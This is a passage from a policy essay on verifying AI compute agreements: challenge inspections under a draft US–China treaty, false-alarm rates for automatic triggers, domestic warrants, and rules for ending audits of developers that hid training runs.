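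Someone also has to check the monitoring equipment. Belfield suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and examining randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the models. Even this limited check needs some surprise, because the operator must not know in advance which racks inspectors will open.

Good monitoring at declared data centres would also push a determined cheat towards undeclared ones, which have no monitoring equipment. It could reduce the need for surprise visits to known sites while increasing the need for them elsewhere.

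### Secrets and false accusations

Developers have good reason to fear inspectors, because a rival who obtained a copy of the model weights would have the finished product, not just the clues that a photograph of a centrifuge hall provides. Managed access removes much of this risk when inspectors only need to count chips. The draft treaty also forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices from a training site.

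Military data centres are harder to inspect. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues concede that other members may see this as unfair. Limiting access could also give a cheating state somewhere to hide a training run. Iraq declared sites sensitive when inspectors were already at the gate, so a treaty should at least make each state list its sensitive data centres before anyone suspects them.

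The draft also creates a problem for countries other than the United States and China. Inspectors should report only what is relevant to the treaty, but the new international body must pass everything it receives to those two governments. Both compete in AI, and a third country might reasonably suspect them of using inspections to study its technology. UNSCOM lost support in the Security Council after similar suspicions about the United States proved justified.

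A government could also make accusations to disrupt a competitor or look around its data centres. The draft limits this by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, and by letting both the accuser and the accused approve the inspectors. The cap would protect honest states from harassment, but it would also protect a dishonest state for the rest of the year if its rivals used all 20 inspections on the wrong buildings.

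### Does it matter that most AI computing is civilian?

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control centre at Uppsala University, point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. So an inspector who finds chips has not found anything illegal. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous capabilities, because someone has to judge what a model can do.

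It matters less for compute reporting. The authority needs to know how much compute the developer used and whether the developer reported the run. Inspectors can investigate both without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

The other worry about civilian data centres is that inspections would burden thousands of ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues give two American examples of industries that already bear such a burden: the nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are present. Both are precedents for permanent inspectors rather than surprise visits, and the danger from a reactor or bad meat is easier to demonstrate than the danger from an unreported training run. Limiting snap access to very large clusters, or to sites where specific evidence points to one, would spare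 nearly all businesses.

### Falling compute needs

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips a month to train today. At that rate, the same job would take:

- about 33,000 chips after one year
- about 11,000 after two years
- about 3,700 after three years
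- about 1,200 after four years

The calculation leaves out chip improvements, which would lower the numbers further. The cluster would already be smaller than the roughly 10,000 chips that satellite images can reliably reveal by early in the third year.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping known data centres within the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden clusters. They conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first of these to become impossible as the clusters shrink. Tracking new chips remains possible for longer because so few companies can make them.

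Inspectors can use a right of entry only if they know which building to enter. As training becomes more efficient, an authority could lower its reporting threshold every year to keep covering the same abilities, but it would then have many more sites to watch. The draft treaty would slow this process by restricting research into more efficient training. That would be much more intrusive than inspections, because governments would have to police what researchers study and publish.

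Falling compute needs weaken the case for relying on snap access in ten years more than they weaken the case for having it now. Training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP will still require a great deal of computing, however capable the resulting models become. But a threshold fixed at those levels could gradually stop covering the models that worry governments.

### Inspections in a draft treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six. The two exceptions, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, put more emphasis on licences and on switches that can disable chips. Aaron Scher helped write three of the six, so the six are not fully independent of each other. Koopmanschap and Barten also left out legal obstacles, how rival states would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen after a violation.

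Scher's 2025 draft is detailed enough to show how an inspection would work:

1. A member state requests an inspection, based on credible information about prohibited AI work.
2. An Executive Council decides by consensus. At first, its only members are the United States and China.
3. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving it.
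4. The inspectors go in and report what is relevant to the treaty.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, only a large majority of the council can stop an inspection, and the accused state has no vote. Under the draft, either of the two members can stop an inspection, including an inspection of its own sites. Challenge inspections would therefore bind every country except the two that lead in AI, though Scher and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

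The United States and China would still have other ways to watch each other. Each would keep using its intelligence services, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve in person any declared training run above 10²² FLOP. A challenge inspection would be most useful at undeclared sites, where these arrangements leave a gap.

The 24-hour deadline is stricter than the chemical convention's five days, but by the draft's figures, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. Inspectors would usually arrive after the run had finished, though they could still find the cluster and prevent another run. Searching vehicles makes sense because a lorry can carry a small cluster away. But if the site is remote, the chips could be gone before any foreign official arrived.

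### If the state refuses

The draft contains no specific penalty for refusing a challenge inspection. The council could find that the refusing state had broken the treaty, then require more monitoring, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The United States and China would again both have to agree to each of these decisions.

Another article lets any member act alone on credible evidence of prohibited AI development. As a last resort, that member could sabotage, seize or bomb a cluster, and the council would review the attack afterwards. China could therefore veto an inspection of a suspected Chinese data centre, but the treaty would let the United States bomb it without a vote, and vice versa. This is dangerous because an inspection might have shown that no prohibited development was taking place. Bombing can also disrupt monitoring, as in Iran, where air strikes ended the inspectors'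 monthly account of the most sensitive uranium.

Baker and colleagues mention a simpler approach from nuclear inspections, which is to presume that a state is hiding a violation if it refuses to cooperate. A treaty can also make refusal itself a violation, so that nobody has to prove what is inside the building.

An innocent state might still refuse in order to protect a military secret. The presumption would be fairer if the state could rebut it by offering another way to settle the question, such as letting inspectors count the chips while keeping everything else covered. A state that rejected every alternative would have a weaker excuse.

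### Automatic triggers

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre proposed inspections that need no accuser. They had studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, and found clear differences between treaties with two members and those with many:

| What they compared | Finding |
|---|---|
| **Who inspects under two-member treaties** | The states inspect each other in 95% of cases |
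| **Inspectors from an international body** | 47.4% of cases under treaties with many members; 4.9% under those with two |
| **Rules against interfering with satellites and similar surveillance** | All ten are in two-member treaties |
| **Remote monitoring** | International bodies use it eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other |

They conclude from this that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own inspection body, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. The body would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and any readings companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important data centres, and would visit other sites if the data looked odd or a member asked. A sufficiently unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

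The figures show how governments have written treaties, not whether the inspections worked. States may have chosen international inspectors for large treaties simply because hundreds of separate inspection arrangements would be unmanageable, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that international inspectors catch more cheating.

Automatic triggers are meant to solve a different problem, which is that states don't demand challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that this happens when the suspect has a powerful protector. They give no figures, and protection can only be part of the explanation, because nobody has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure, even against unprotected countries. An automatic trigger would still help with several of the likely causes, because no government would have to make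 the accusation, reveal its intelligence or take the blame if inspectors found nothing.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent a month, 1,000 honest clusters would produce about 120 a year. A country with half of those clusters would face 60 unnecessary inspections a year, three times the cap in the draft treaty. Inspectors should therefore travel only if a second, equally accurate check also points to a problem, which would cut the worldwide total to about one a year. This fits the gradual response to ambiguous evidence that Baker and colleagues recommend.

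Automatic triggers also depend on accurate data, and a state hiding a cluster might be the one supplying the electricity figures for the area. A state that would refuse an inspection demanded by a rival could also refuse one triggered automatically.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work and don't try to judge whether the United States and China would accept such a treaty. They also expect trouble keeping inspectors, because international weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Low pay would also make confidentiality harder to protect, since an inspector who left for a competitor could take secrets along. The inspection rules would need constant revision because AI changes substantially every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical convention's procedures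 from 1997 still largely work.

### A warrant at home

National regulators can avoid most of these problems because they can go to court. A judge can examine the evidence without alerting the company and limit the search to particular buildings and records. If the company refuses entry, the police can help. American law already provides for a warrant when a business refuses an IAEA visit, and European competition officials carry out surprise searches.

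A domestic power could work in stages. As soon as a regulator had a credible lead, it could order the company to preserve its records. One specific piece of evidence, such as an engineer's account of an unreported run, might justify a warrant to search offices and copy job logs. Access to model weights should require stronger evidence and an explanation of why the logs were not enough.

The main risk at home is abuse by the government. Officials might search a company because it had criticised them, or act on a false tip from a competitor. Scher and colleagues recommend narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards against misuse of their own system, and both would suit a domestic law. Requiring a judge's approval would add a check from outside the regulator, and the regulator could publish how many searches it made each year and how many found a violation.

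A court order also cannot give inspectors access to a data centre in another country, and a regulator is unlikely to search its own government's secret AI project. Domestic snap access is therefore useful against companies but does little to reassure a rival state.

### Reciprocal visits between rivals

No court or police force can make two rival governments admit inspectors, but the governments can trade access. The United States and China each have data centres that the other would like to see. The INF treaty at first allowed each side up to 20 short-notice visits a year. These visits needed no approval and did not imply an accusation.

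The draft AI treaty also sets the number at 20, but each of its challenge inspections depends on a vote. A better arrangement would let each state visit a limited number of declared data centres every year without giving a reason. It would also allow inspections of undeclared sites unless a large majority of council members, excluding the accuser and the accused, voted to stop them. This would require a larger council, because the draft's council has only two members and excluding both would leave nobody to vote.

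Even supporters of a strict treaty do not expect to start with inspections. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their full agreement did not exist, and sketched a possible staged route to it. In the second stage, the United States and China would begin a form of compute reporting, telling each other the location and size of their data centres every year and announcing major training runs in advance. Challenge inspections would come only with the full agreement, two stages later. Until then, each government would have to check the other's reports against its own intelligence.

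### What could close a case?

The power to seek a warrant could stay in the law permanently, as search powers do in other fields. But intensive access to a developer that has hidden a training run should be temporary. That developer might face surprise audits of all its data centres, for example, while an honest competitor would be searched only if there was evidence against it.

Before ending the intensive audits, an authority would want to know that the developer could not be running another secret project and that the illegally trained model was gone. Another project would need machines, which are large, expensive and countable. The model is harder to account for because it is a file. A model with 300 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 600 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Auditors can watch a developer delete every known copy, but no search can prove that nobody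 kept another.

It makes sense to end the audits once the authority is satisfied about the computers, but to keep a permanent ban on using the model. If a copy turned up later, the authority could reopen the case. If the audits had to continue until the developer proved that no copy survived, they might never end. Iraq faced a similar problem when it could not prove that its missing weapons no longer existed.

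A surviving copy of a hidden model matters less if others may keep improving AI. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, developers could train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of the computing after three years. The hidden model would still be illegal, and perhaps dangerous, but it would give its owner much less of an advantage. Under a treaty that froze AI progress, a surviving copy could remain ahead of every legal model for decades. A fixed end date for snap inspections is therefore easier to defend under a reporting law than under a halt.

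### Comparing end rules for AI audits

| End rule | When intensive audits stop | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip accounts** | The developer has explained so much of its computing that the rest could not fit another large run | Tests whether a repeat was possible | Needs very precise records and misses chips that nobody has listed |
| **Clean audits** | Auditors have made a set number of surprise visits in a row without obstruction or a discovery | Rewards cooperation and allows many tests a year | Repeating the same audit repeats its blind spots |
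| **A date with renewal** | A term ends unless the authority names an unresolved issue and a judge or board agrees to extend it | Forces a regular decision | A developer may try to wait for the date |

Scher and Thiergart suggest using compute accounting to show that a data centre has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. The same test could determine when to stop the audits.

The test becomes harder over a longer period. In a year, 100,000 H100s provide 876 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million of these, or 0.8 per cent, so a developer could hide one by setting aside about 800 chips for the whole year. To rule this out, the developer would have to account for more than 99 per cent of its computing. For a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 92 per cent would be enough. Auditors can't reliably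 reach 99 per cent with present methods, and even 92 per cent would be difficult when utilisation varies so much between tasks.

Clean audits can build confidence faster for AI than for nuclear programmes, because AI auditors can return every few months. If each audit had a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden project, it would take nine clean rounds to lower the probability that one exists from 50 per cent to below 5. Those rounds would take a little over two years at one every three months, rather than nine years at one a year. But if the project is in a building the auditors don't know about, repeating the audits elsewhere may never reveal it.

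A combination would work better than any of these rules alone. A national regulator could start with two years of quarterly surprise audits. The developer would then return to ordinary reporting unless the regulator could point to a specific problem, such as missing chips, a lot of unexplained computing or an audit the developer had obstructed. A judge would decide whether that justified another year. An obstructed audit would not count as clean, so the developer would gain nothing by stalling.

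Between states, a board would have to take the judge's place, and no single member should be able to keep the audits going. The draft treaty is weak on this point because its council can require extra monitoring after a violation, but the text sets no date or condition for ending it. The treaty never expires and can be changed only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable all its large AI clusters.

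The draft requires members to update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days, and a better rule could build on this. The council could agree in advance to end extra monitoring once inspectors had verified eight updates in a row, covering about two years, unless a majority of an enlarged council voted to continue.
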